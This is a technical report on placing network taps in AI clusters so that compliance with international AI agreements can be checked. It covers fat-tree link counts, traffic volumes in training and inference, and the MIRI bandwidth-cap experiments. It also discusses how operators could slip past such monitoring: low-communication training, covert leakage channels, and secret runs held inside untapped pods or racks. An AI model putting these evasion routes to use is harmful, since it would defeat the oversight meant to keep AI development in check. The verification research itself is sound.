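# Choosing where to place network taps in AI clusters

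## Taps and the networks inside an AI cluster

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a network link without interrupting it. Companies have long used taps to look for intruders and diagnose faults. Researchers now propose using them to show an outside inspector what a large AI cluster is doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, and they list taps among six largely independent ways of checking compliance. A draft treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters. The literature calls the operator of such a cluster the Prover and the party that checks its claims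 the Verifier.

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a published reference design, uses 24,576 cables to network 8,192 accelerators (the GPUs, TPUs and similar chips that do the AI computation). Putting a tap and a recorder on every cable would be costly and slow. A verifier who taps only the few fibers that leave the building learns what goes in and out but gets no direct record of the computation. The placement problem is to find the smallest set of links that traffic spanning the cluster cannot avoid.

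### What a tap copies

A passive tap on optical fiber is a splitter that diverts part of the light to the verifier's equipment, while the rest continues to its destination somewhat dimmer. An active tap receives the signal and sends it out again, which adds delay but allows the device to clean up details of the traffic. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, prefers active taps where a data center connects to the outside world, since traffic there is light and tolerates delay, and passive taps on the fast links between accelerators. Copper cables are harder to tap because electrical signals this fast can't be split passively. A device has to digitize and regenerate them instead, and Cankaya expects at least a year of lead time before anyone could manufacture such a tap.

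The tap copies a stream of packets, each with a header (addresses and bookkeeping) and a payload (the data itself). The verifier doesn't need to keep the payload. In Cankaya's protocol, the tap records the time, the header and a hash of the payload, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes. The operator stores the originals and must produce them when the verifier challenges a fingerprint. A secure facility then compares the originals with the fingerprints, so the verifier gets firm evidence without reading the operator's model or data. The scheme can still work with encryption, because the tap can hash the encrypted traffic and the operator can keep the keys for later checks.

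### Traffic in and out, and traffic inside

Network diagrams usually show the outside world at the top, so traffic entering or leaving a data center is called north-south, and traffic between servers inside it is called east-west (Lapukhov, Premji and Mitchell, 2016, *Use of BGP for Routing in Large-Scale Data Centers*). In an AI cluster, east-west traffic is far larger. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs answering users' requests send out about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second at 250 bytes per token, including packaging. Thirty-two such groups, with 8,192 accelerators in all, would send out about 25 gigabits per second. By comparison, each accelerator in NVIDIA's design has its own 400-gigabit link to the internal network.

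North-south links are therefore the cheap place to begin. Cankaya argues that perfect capture there would make every other tap unnecessary, because instructions, inputs and results all have to cross the building's edge. But capture may not be perfect, since some information can leak through packet timing or spare header fields. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second might still escape after countermeasures. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years to leave the building, but a page of text would take only a few minutes. A forbidden model could therefore stay inside and still be useful to its owner.

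Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a device for this edge in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. In their design, a packet goes from the wide-area router to a gateway that removes its outer encryption, then through the device, which hashes it, and over the internal network to a server. Replies take the same route in reverse. They concede that a tap there makes it harder to get a secret job's results out but does not directly prevent the job. East-west taps provide evidence of the job itself, because they copy the numbers that accelerators exchange while they work.

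Sources define "east-west" and "north-south" differently. Cankaya counts traffic between servers and storage as east-west, whereas NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the Rubin generation of 2026 places storage on a north-south network. An agreement that required taps on "all north-south links" would cover storage links under NVIDIA's definition but not under Cankaya's, so it is safer to name the physical network.

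### The path of a packet

Most large clusters arrange their switches in tiers, in a pattern called a fat-tree or folded Clos network. Leaf switches form the lowest tier and connect to the servers, spine switches connect the leaves into groups called pods, and core switches connect the pods. In a fat-tree, each tier has enough links to carry all the traffic from below.

Suppose an accelerator sends a packet to an accelerator in a different pod. The packet leaves the server through a network card and reaches a leaf switch. The destination isn't connected to that leaf, so the leaf forwards the packet through an uplink to a spine switch. Because the destination is in another pod, the spine sends the packet up to a core switch, which has links to every pod. The packet then goes down to a spine in the destination's pod, to the destination's leaf, and to its server. In total, it crosses six cables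 and five switches.

On the way up, a packet can take almost any uplink, so switches spread traffic over all the equally good paths. Some networks scatter the packets of a single message across these paths, according to *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force. A tap on one uplink may therefore capture only part of a conversation. To be sure of capturing all of it, the verifier has to cover every parallel path.

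The packet also goes only as high in the network as it needs to. If the sender and receiver share a leaf switch, the packet never reaches a spine, and if they share a pod, it never reaches the core. Taps at a higher tier cannot capture traffic that stays below it, however many there are. North-south traffic, by contrast, has to pass through every level of its hierarchy to get out.

### The networks a server joins

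A server in an AI cluster usually belongs to several networks at once. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for H200 servers, the generation used in the 8,192-accelerator design, describes four. The compute network carries traffic between accelerators, and each server has eight 400-gigabit connections to it, one per GPU. The storage network brings in training data and takes away checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in training. It must provide each server with at least 40 gigabytes per second, a tenth of the server's compute bandwidth. A front-end network, which NVIDIA calls "in-band management", links servers to the job scheduler, the users and the internet. The "out-of-band" management network connects to a small control processor in each server, which staff can use to restart or repair the machine. Its switch ports run at only one gigabit per second.

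Other operators divide their networks differently. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with only two physically separate networks, one for communication between accelerators and one for datasets, checkpoints and management. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the B300 generation, the front-end and management networks share Ethernet equipment, and software tags keep their traffic apart. Cankaya considers a wire's position better evidence than a tag in a packet header, which is a reason for a verifier to prefer physical separation. But separation is seldom complete. Even in the H200 design, the management network connects to the front-end network. A storage network with a tenth of the compute bandwidth is also still fast, so an inspector who has covered the compute cables also has to consider what else could carry accelerator traffic.

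### Rails, planes and other terms

A rail is the set of accelerators that hold the same position in every server, all wired to the same leaf switch. GPU 1 of each server connects to leaf 1, GPU 2 to leaf 2, and so on. Juniper's *Backend GPU Rail Optimized Stripe Architecture* describes this scheme. Traffic between accelerators on the same rail crosses only one switch. Lockwood calculates in online notes on cluster design that a 64-port leaf switch reaches 32 servers with rails and only 4 without. Rails also change which traffic passes through a tap placed above the leaf switches.

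A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by very fast short-range links, below the switched network. In the H200 server, it is eight GPUs connected by NVIDIA's NVLink. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes the Blackwell NVL72's domain as a whole rack of 72 GPUs, each with a separate network card for traffic beyond the rack. The links inside the rack are copper, so optical taps cannot reach their traffic. Cankaya expects these domains to keep growing, which would put more of the interesting traffic out of reach.

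Planes are physically separate parallel networks that connect the same accelerators. In the B300 design, each GPU has two 400-gigabit links, one into each of two planes, and the planes do not meet at a core tier. If one cable fails, the GPU stays connected at half its bandwidth. A verifier who taps only one plane misses the traffic on the other. Lockwood uses "plane" for what NVIDIA calls a rail, but the terms are worth distinguishing because rails in NVIDIA's fat-trees meet at the spine.

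Oversubscription is the ratio of a tier's downward capacity to its upward capacity. If all links run at the same speed, a leaf with 32 ports down and 32 up has a ratio of 1:1, which engineers call non-blocking, and one with 48 down and 16 up has a ratio of 3:1. Calabria and colleagues give 1:1 as the target for training networks and say that 2:1 or 4:1 may be enough for inference, which means running a finished model. An oversubscribed tier has fewer uplinks to tap.

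An optical circuit switch (OCS) redirects light between fibers, commonly with tiny mirrors, and doesn't read packets. The mirrors move in milliseconds, but *An Information-Geometric Framework* puts the full change of connection, including the restart of network cards and optical modules, at a matter of seconds. *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters* (2026) uses these switches in place of the core of a fat-tree network. The switches can change what a fiber connects to without anyone moving the cable, so a cable map alone no longer shows which machines' traffic a tap copies.

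### Training and inference traffic

Training a large model produces heavy east-west traffic for two main reasons. One is that operators train several copies of the model at once on different data. After each step, every copy has its own gradients, the proposed corrections to the model's parameters, and the copies have to add them together before any can continue. A common method is to pass the data around a ring, and according to Calabria and colleagues, each of N participants then sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data. With 100 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, the data amount to 200 gigabytes, so with eight copies, each copy sends 350 gigabytes at every step.

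The other reason is that one copy rarely fits on one accelerator. Operators may place successive layers of the model on different machines, which then pass activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) forward and gradients back. Or they may divide individual layers among accelerators. This requires exchanges within each layer, so operators mostly do it inside a single server. Where the operator puts the copies determines what a tap can capture. If each copy fits in one pod and different pods hold different copies, the gradients cross the core tier but the activations do not.

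Inference looks modest from outside, with requests coming in and text going out. Inside, a large model again spreads over many machines. Many services also split the work into a prefill phase, which reads the prompt, and a decode phase, which writes the answer, and run them on separate groups of accelerators. Between the two goes the KV cache, the model's stored working state for that conversation. Its size in bytes is

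2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number.

A model with 80 layers, 8 such heads of dimension 128 and two-byte numbers would produce about 3.3 gigabytes for a 10,000-token prompt. At Cankaya's figure of 250 bytes per token, a 1,000-token answer adds only 0.25 megabytes to the traffic leaving the building.

The draft treaty proposes to limit bandwidth and delay between chips to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. The two still differ in their network demands, but less than they once did. DeepSeek, whose published figures underlie Cankaya's estimate, ran each decode group across 18 servers, and models that send every token to a few of many specialist sub-networks need dense exchanges between servers even during inference. Traffic volume alone is a poor guide, so a verifier would also want to know the pattern. Gradient exchange recurs at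 every training step and involves all the copies of the model, whereas a KV cache moves from one group of machines to another when needed for a request.

### A cluster of 8,192 accelerators

NVIDIA's design is a useful example of the placement problem because it is large and its regular layout is easy to count by hand. It has 1,024 servers with eight accelerators each, divided into 32 standard blocks called scalable units. Each scalable unit has 32 servers, or 256 accelerators, and eight leaf switches, one per rail. All switches have 64 ports. Each leaf uses half its ports for accelerators and half for uplinks, so the network is not oversubscribed. The full compute network has 256 leaf, 256 spine and 128 core switches.

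NVIDIA publishes these totals without grouping the switches into pods, but the standard fat-tree design implies a grouping. With 64-port switches, 32 leaves and 32 spines make up a pod of 1,024 accelerators. Four scalable units fill a pod, and eight pods make up the cluster. Other arrangements can have the same totals. Lockwood reaches the same number of accelerators and the same switch counts by grouping the upper switches into eight large "virtual" spines, with every leaf connected to all eight, so an inventory of switches can't replace a record of the wiring.

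In the eight-pod arrangement, the position of two accelerators determines how far their traffic climbs and which taps could copy it.

| Position of the two accelerators | Highest point reached | Switches crossed | Links where a tap would copy the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same server, using NVLink | Scale-up domain | None in the compute network | None in the compute network |
| Same scalable unit, same rail | Leaf | 1 | Server–leaf |
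| Same pod, different leaves | Spine | 3 | Server–leaf, leaf–spine |
| Different pods | Core | 5 | Server–leaf, leaf–spine, spine–core |

A verifier who tapped every link between spine and core would therefore copy all compute traffic between pods but none within them. Up to 1,024 accelerators in one pod could work together without their traffic crossing a tap. Baker and colleagues aim their verification at uses of thousands of chips over several months, and a single pod of this size is at or just below that range. Other designs have larger pods, however. Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya warns that with taps only on the links between them, an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod unrecorded.

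## Deciding what the taps must be able to see

Taps on every link between spine and core in the 8,192-accelerator cluster still miss the traffic inside each of its eight pods of 1,024 accelerators. Whether those pods are too large to leave unmonitored depends on the rule the verifier is checking. A limit on the size of training runs requires different taps than a ban on a particular model, so choosing where to place taps starts with the wording of the agreement.

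### Turning a rule into a group size

Many proposed rules limit the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers with fractional parts). A tap can't count operations, but accelerators that train one model together have to exchange data, so the verifier can restate the rule as a network requirement that no unobserved group be large enough to break the rule alone. An unobserved group is the largest set of accelerators that can exchange traffic without crossing a tap.

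The smallest group that could break the rule has

N = F / (r × u × T)

accelerators. F is the compute limit in operations, r is the rated speed of one chip in operations per second, u is its utilization (the share of the rated speed that a real job achieves), and T is the time allowed, in seconds. The denominator is the work one chip can do in that time.

The limit could be 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of the H200s in the running example, does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, so N is about 3,200. One pod of H200s would need about 283 days to reach the limit, so taps at the core tier would satisfy the rule with a threefold margin.

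Other inputs change the answer considerably. NVIDIA rates each GPU in its Blackwell NVL72 racks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| Compute limit | Chip speed (operations per second) | Utilization | Time allowed | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 90 days | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 90 days | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | 90 days | 1,300 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | 90 days | 12,900 |
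| 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 90% | 90 days | 1,400 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 90% | 90 days | 570 |
| 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 1 year | 790 |

At a limit of 10²⁶, the whole 8,192-accelerator cluster is smaller than N, so the verifier would need no internal taps to enforce the rule. At 10²⁵ with Blackwell chips, a pod of 1,024 is uncomfortably close to N at 40% utilization and well over it at 90%.

Utilization is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on the operator's engineering. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A cautious verifier would use the highest plausible value, since assuming a lower one makes the permitted group larger. The agreement also has to specify which operations count. Chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so an operator who can train in 8 bits needs about half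 as many chips.

Choosing the time allowed is complicated because a training run can save a checkpoint, stop and resume later. An inspection every 90 days doesn't limit a run to 90 days unless something prevents the work from carrying over. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes one way to prevent this. The verifier fills a machine's memory and disks with random data that the machine cannot compress, then asks for random pieces of it back. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for the disks inside the servers. A checkpoint kept elsewhere would have to return over the storage network, where a tap could copy it.

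The compute limit also goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. If the agreement lowered its limit to match, N in the first row of the table would fall from 3,200 to about 360 in two years, and taps that were adequate when installed would then be too high in the network.

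For some rules the formula gives no useful number. A model with 671 billion parameters takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory in a single eight-GPU H200 server. If the agreement bans running that model, the dangerous group is one server, and no tap on the switched network can divide it further. Cankaya doubts that totals such as training operations would help a verifier much with rules of this kind, for example a list of approved models. He would instead capture evidence that identifies every forward pass (each run of data through a model). That evidence comes mainly from requests and answers, which cross different links from the gradients.

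### What has to cross a boundary

Keeping every unobserved group below N helps only if a larger group would have to send a substantial amount of data past a tap. Suppose an operator splits a training run between two halves of a cluster, each with its own copies of the model. Each half adds up its own gradients, then the halves exchange totals. One full set of gradients crosses the boundary in each direction, however many chips are on either side.

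Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use a model with 671 billion parameters as an example in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. At two bytes per gradient, one set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. With a training step every ten seconds, the boundary has to carry 134 gigabytes per second each way. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second each way, so three links are enough. Scher and Thiergart calculate nearly the same rate, about 131 gigabytes per second each way, for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and took 6.2 seconds per step.

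This flow is enormous by most standards but small for an AI cluster. Each pod in the running example has about a thousand links to the core tier (the next section counts them). If a verifier tapped 99% of them, the remaining ten could carry 500 gigabytes per second each way, almost four times what the 671-billion-parameter model needs. The verifier therefore has to tap every link that crosses the boundary, and an inspector can't dismiss even a handful of unexplained links as negligible.

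Dividing the model instead of the data makes little difference. If half the cluster holds the early layers and half the late ones, every token's activations cross the boundary in the forward pass, and gradients of the same size return in the backward pass. Llama 3.1 has 16,384 activation values per token, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. Scher and Thiergart put its training speed at 2.6 million tokens per second, or 85 gigabytes per second each way.

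Both calculations assume that the two halves stay synchronized. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, relaxes that assumption. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging the accumulated change in the parameters with the other groups. Developers can also compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart think each technique would likely cut traffic a hundredfold, and they multiply the two reductions while warning that this is only a rough estimate. For the 671-billion-parameter model, the traffic in each direction would be as follows.

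| How the two halves synchronize | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.34 TB | 10 seconds | 134 GB/s |
| Every 100 steps | 1.34 TB | 1,000 seconds | 1.34 GB/s |
| Every 500 steps | 1.34 TB | 5,000 seconds | 268 MB/s |
| Every 100 steps, with hundredfold compression | 13.4 GB | 1,000 seconds | 13.4 MB/s |

The evidence behind the lower rows is thinner than for the top one. The results available to Scher and Thiergart in 2024 covered models of 150 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The smaller model lost little performance with 500 steps between exchanges, but the larger one did slightly worse than with ordinary training at 125 steps and worse still at 500. The compression figure came from fine-tuning an existing model, not training one from scratch. Even so, a verifier planning for the next several years would be unwise to assume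 these methods will fail at scale.

A tap copies slow traffic as well as fast, so it still captures low-communication training that crosses its link. But an inspector has to consider more paths, because slower networks can also carry this kind of training. A port on the H200 design's slow management network can carry 125 megabytes per second, about a thousandth of what synchronization at every step requires but nine times the rate in the last row of the table. An agreement written only for ordinary training might not cover such a network.

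Training also becomes harder to recognize by volume alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs answering requests needs about 1.4 megabytes per second if each token takes two bytes. But with the usual formatting around each token, Cankaya's estimate for 256 GPUs is 96 megabytes per second, seven times the rate of the compressed training run. An inspector can tell the two apart using the content a tap copies. Counting bytes is enough only if the operator adds the formatting outside the boundary.

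### The MIRI experiments

Counting bytes is still attractive because it is cheap and reveals little about the operator's work. Scher and Thiergart proposed capping the bandwidth between groups of 128 chips at 125 kilobytes per second each way. They estimated that this would be enough for the tokens of a text service, but about a hundred times too little for compressed low-communication training. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published experiments that tested the idea on real hardware. They studied caps rather than taps, but their measurements of how much traffic crosses a boundary during different jobs are also relevant to tap placement.

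The experiments used two rented servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. The training jobs continued training two existing language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, and each job ran across both servers. The inference jobs ran a 70-billion-parameter text model, an image generator and a video generator. A monitoring program on each server reported traffic every 15 seconds.

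Training sent between 1 and 3 gigabytes per second from server to server, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert for sustained traffic above 1 megabyte per second and another at 2 gigabytes in an hour. They also proposed 1 megabyte per second as a hard cap. Image generation came closest to that limit without exceeding it, with peaks of 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit even when the job was legitimate, so they suggest exceptions for rare, one-way transfers, perhaps after a trusted server has checked the model.

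They then tried DiLoCo on the 8-billion-parameter model, with each server training alone for 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Long silences and short bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second replaced the steady stream, and the alert caught the bursts easily. A hard cap of one megabyte per second would have been less decisive, because 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours to transfer, compared with about 116 days for 10 terabytes.

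A test on two servers can show that the mechanism works, that the gap between training and inference traffic exists in practice, and that one straightforward form of low-communication training leaves an obvious trace. It cannot show how wide the gap is in a production cluster, because the text model ran inside a single server and almost nothing except requests and answers had to travel between the two. A large commercial model runs across many servers, as in DeepSeek's decode groups, and these exchange activations constantly even during inference. The measured gap therefore applies to a boundary drawn around a whole copy of the model. Between individual servers inside that boundary, a cap of one megabyte per second would stop ordinary inference.

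The comparison with DiLoCo has a similar weakness. At every step, the ordinary training runs exchanged gradients and also gathered the model's parameters from both servers. Copies of the model that each fit on one side of a boundary only need to exchange gradients, so part of the hundredfold saving comes from using a baseline that sent more data than such copies would.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other limits. Their monitor is software on the operator's own machines, which they call trivially spoofable, and it covered only the main network port and the connections inside each server. They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text and learns from a small amount of conventional training, or LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the parameters. Either could make a training job's traffic look more like inference traffic. Taps on the fiber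 would remove the need to trust the operator's software, but the traffic from these jobs would still need to be tested.

### Whether taps at the edge are enough

If the traffic inside a cluster is this hard to cover, a verifier might prefer to place taps only at the edge of the building. Cankaya argues that perfect capture there would suffice in theory. This depends on the verifier being able to recompute every output from the captured inputs and the cluster's declared state, so that it can spot any output they don't explain.

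For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens per second, he calculates that smuggling out 0.1% of the output would take 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second, and 0.01% would take at least 160 kilobits per second. Even the smaller figure is over a thousand times the 100 bits per second that he expects to leak past a well-designed edge tap. Leaks by other physical means look similarly slow. The fastest he found in the literature, radio signals from a computer's memory, reached about 1,000 bits per second at three meters.

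The argument is strongest against secret inference, which an operator runs for its output. It is weaker against secret training, since a forbidden model can stay inside the building until the operator withdraws from the agreement. Edge taps would also show the verifier how many requests the cluster answered, but not what the rest of its chips were doing. The verifier could estimate how much chip time those requests needed and ask about the remainder, but the estimate would be loose because the range of possible utilization is wide. Cankaya describes his leakage figures as informed guesses and calls the capacity of hidden channels the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps are enough.

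For this reason he treats internal taps as a second line of defense. The numbers that accelerators exchange are nearly unique, so a captured piece can confirm or contradict a declared job. The location of the taps determines which violations they can expose. Taps on the storage network may reveal that somebody has loaded an undeclared model, but they miss extra use of a declared one. Taps on the compute network copy the gradient exchange.

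Baker and colleagues worry instead that the easier a tap is to build, the less it captures. A tap on the connections between a chip and its memory, or between neighboring chips, would capture almost everything, but it would require changes to proprietary hardware that moves terabytes per second, some of it in the same package as the chip. Taps at the level of the server or above would handle speeds nearer 100 gigabytes per second and work with more open designs, but they would miss much of the communication. Baker and colleagues suggest that such taps may be more useful as a supplement to re-running parts of the declared work than as a guarantee on their own.

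How serious this objection is depends on the rule. To enforce a compute limit, the verifier doesn't need to know what happens inside a group of chips too small to break it. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, 90 days and chips of 10¹⁵ operations per second, N is 1,400 even at 90% utilization, so the verifier doesn't need to see inside pods of 1,024. The objection matters more as chips get faster. With Blackwell chips, N falls to 570 under the same assumptions, so taps at the core tier are no longer enough.

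Eventually, a large training run could fit inside a single rack. To perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, a group of chips needs a combined rated speed of about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. When NVIDIA announced its planned NVL576 rack in 2025, it gave a speed of about 5 × 10¹⁸ for 8-bit training. Cankaya considers secret work inside such a copper-connected rack arguably the worst case for a verifier, since optical taps can't reach it, and relies on edge and storage taps to cover it.

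For clusters that only run finished models, the verifier can also bring the edge closer to the chips. In his system overview, Cankaya proposes perimeters of a few hundred accelerators, connected to the outside only through tapped front-end links. Requests and answers would cross the taps, while activations and KV caches would stay within each perimeter. Front-end traffic is also easier to interpret because it consists of tokens, whereas the compute network carries arrays of numbers that mean little without a record of the job that produced them. In the running example, the operator could disconnect the 32 scalable units from one another on the compute network. Each unit of 256 accelerators would then need about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations on its own.

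Such small perimeters won't work for a cluster that trains large models. Either the perimeter must grow to contain the whole training run, or the verifier must tap the compute network. The choice between edge taps and internal taps therefore depends partly on what the operator is allowed to do.

Small groups can still pool their work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each that jointly train a model none of them could train alone. The eight pods of a single cluster could do the same by exchanging parameter changes over the front-end or storage network. Tapping only the core links limits what each pod can do alone, but the verifier still has to find every slower route between pods.

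## Counting the links to tap in a fat-tree

A verifier can find every route between two groups of machines by treating the cluster as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points are accelerators, switches, storage machines and anything else that can pass on data, and the lines are the links between them. In the 1950s, mathematicians solved the problem of finding the fewest links that a verifier must tap to cover every route between two groups.

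### Cuts and flows

A cut is a set of links whose removal separates two parts of a network. Ford and Fulkerson's *Maximal Flow Through a Network* defines it as a set that contains at least one link from every path between the two parts. A verifier who taps every link in a cut is therefore guaranteed a copy of every packet that crosses from one part to the other, whichever route the switches choose.

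The verifier can also use the max-flow min-cut theorem to check whether a smaller set of taps would do. Ford and Fulkerson proved that, when each link has a capacity, the maximum flow from one group to the other equals the total capacity of the smallest cut between them. If every link has a capacity of one, the fewest taps that separate the two groups equals the largest number of paths between them that share no link. If some links are more expensive to tap than others, setting each link's capacity to the price of tapping it makes the smallest cut the cheapest one.

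In the running example, each pod has 1,024 accelerators and 1,024 links to the core tier. Tapping those links covers all traffic between the pod and the rest of the compute network. The network is non-blocking, so every accelerator in the pod can have its own path out that shares no link with the others. Fewer than 1,024 taps would therefore leave at least one path untapped, wherever the verifier put them.

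Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, traces the theorem's military origin to a secret 1955 report in which T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross looked for the lowest-capacity set of links whose removal would sever the Soviet rail network from Eastern Europe. Their model had 44 points and 105 links. They found a flow of 163,000 tons and a cut of the same capacity, which they labeled "the bottleneck". They objected to rail specialists' tendency to treat a network as a bundle of through lines, because traffic might still get through by another route even if an attacker closed every line in the bundle. A verifier who taps the usual path between two machines makes the same mistake, because a fat-tree has hundreds of other paths between them.

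### The networks that belong in the graph

A cut of the compute network may not separate the cluster, because servers can also exchange data over the storage, front-end and management networks, which may be fast enough for low-communication training. If the verifier taps all 8,192 links between spine and core but not the storage network, the largest unobserved group on the graph is still the whole cluster.

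Operators divide these networks differently, so the verifier has to draw the graph from the specific cluster. AMD's *Reference Cluster Design Architecture* (2025) allows for up to five kinds of front-side connection on each server, two of them optional. Cankaya notes that several taps along a path help expose unexpected routing.

These networks have far fewer links than the compute network, but the number the verifier has to tap depends on their layout. NVIDIA's *Major Components* estimates the cables for a cluster of 127 servers, almost the size of one pod in the running example. The in-band network has 254 cables to the servers, two for each, but only four uplinks to the rest of the data center. If every pod had its own in-band network like this one, four taps per pod, or 32 for the cluster, would cover all in-band traffic between pods. If instead one in-band switch served machines from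 several pods, traffic could pass between pods without crossing an uplink, so the verifier would have to tap the server connections, about 2,048 of them.

Management ports raise the same issue. The 127-server design has one copper cable per server, so the running example would have about 1,024 of these cables. An inspector would much prefer each pod to have its own management switches, with a few tapped links above them.

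### How many links each tier has

*A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat, 2008) gives the standard description of a fat-tree for data centers. All the switches are identical and have k ports each. The network has k pods, each with k/2 leaf switches and k/2 spine switches. Each leaf uses half its ports for machines and the other half for uplinks, one to each spine in the pod. Each spine uses half its ports for leaves and half for the core. There are (k/2)² core switches, each with one link to every pod.

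The link counts follow by multiplication.

- Between accelerators and leaves, k pods × k/2 leaves × k/2 ports = k³/4 links.
- Between leaves and spines, k pods × k/2 leaves × k/2 uplinks = k³/4 links.
- Between spines and core, k pods × k/2 spines × k/2 uplinks = k³/4 links.

Each accelerator has one link to its leaf, so there are also k³/4 accelerators. With 64-port switches, a full fat-tree has 65,536 accelerators and 65,536 links at each tier. The running example has only eight of the possible 64 pods. P pods have P × k²/4 links at each tier, so the example has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192, which matches NVIDIA's cable counts.

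The unobserved group at each tier also depends on how servers connect to leaf switches. The table below assumes conventional wiring, in which all eight of a server's connections go to the same leaf. NVIDIA's actual design uses rails, which would change the table's middle row. AMD calls conventional wiring a "fat tree" and contrasts it with rail wiring, although the switches above the servers form the same kind of tiered network in both. An agreement that uses the term would have to define it.

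| Where the verifier puts taps | Links | Largest unobserved group | Members of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server–leaf | 8,192 | 8 accelerators | One server, connected internally by NVLink |
| Leaf–spine | 8,192 | 32 accelerators | Four servers on one leaf switch |
| Spine–core | 8,192 | 1,024 accelerators | One pod |

A non-blocking fat-tree has as many links at the top as at the bottom, so a few taps at the top can't cover everything below. Moving the taps up a tier takes just as many taps and enlarges the unobserved group, here by a factor of 4 and then of 32. Tapping high in the network therefore needs some other justification, such as easier access or cheaper fiber optics.

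Larger switches can connect the same number of accelerators in fewer tiers. With k-port switches, a three-tier fat-tree holds up to k³/4 accelerators and a two-tier one holds up to k²/2. An operator could therefore connect 8,192 accelerators with 32-port switches in three tiers or with 128-port switches in two.

| Ports per switch | Switch tiers | Links at the top tier | Largest unobserved group with taps there |
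|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 8,192 | 256 |
| 64 | 3 | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| 128 | 2 | 8,192 | 64 |

A rule requiring taps on the top tier would therefore produce very different coverage in clusters of the same size. Coverage would also jump between NVIDIA's designs of different sizes. Its configurations of 1,024 and 2,048 accelerators have no core switches, so with conventional wiring, top-tier taps would leave untapped groups of 32 accelerators, compared with 1,024 in the larger clusters.

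The equal counts also provide a quick check on an operator's arithmetic. Juniper's *Calculating the number of leaf and spine nodes, Servers, and GPUs* gives 32,768 leaf uplinks for a non-blocking cluster of 16,384 GPUs, but the correct number is 16,384. The example takes the number of GPUs per block from a 64-port switch and the number of uplinks from a 128-port one. An honest mistake like this would be obvious in a topology declaration, because the uplinks should match the accelerators one for one.

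These counts assume that all links run at the same speed. If the spine–core links ran at 800 gigabits per second and the accelerators' links at 400, only 4,096 spine–core links would be needed for the same bandwidth. The verifier would need fewer taps, but each would handle twice the traffic.

### Oversubscribed networks

Many operators give the upper tiers of the network less bandwidth than the lower ones. Al-Fares and colleagues reported that typical data center designs in 2008 had oversubscription ratios between 2.5:1 and 8:1, mostly to save on expensive switches. With 4:1 oversubscription above the pods, each pod in the running example would have 256 links to the core, and the top tier would have 8 × 256 = 2,048 links. A verifier could then separate the pods with a quarter as many taps, but the unobserved group would still be 1,024.

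New, expensive clusters can be oversubscribed too. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network for a one-gigawatt AI cluster that spans several buildings. A layer of switches that Meta calls backend aggregation sits above the networks that connect GPUs within a region. The oversubscription ratio between the two is typically about 4.5:1, and one of the designs has 4.98:1. At 4.5:1, the running example would have about 1,820 links above its pods.

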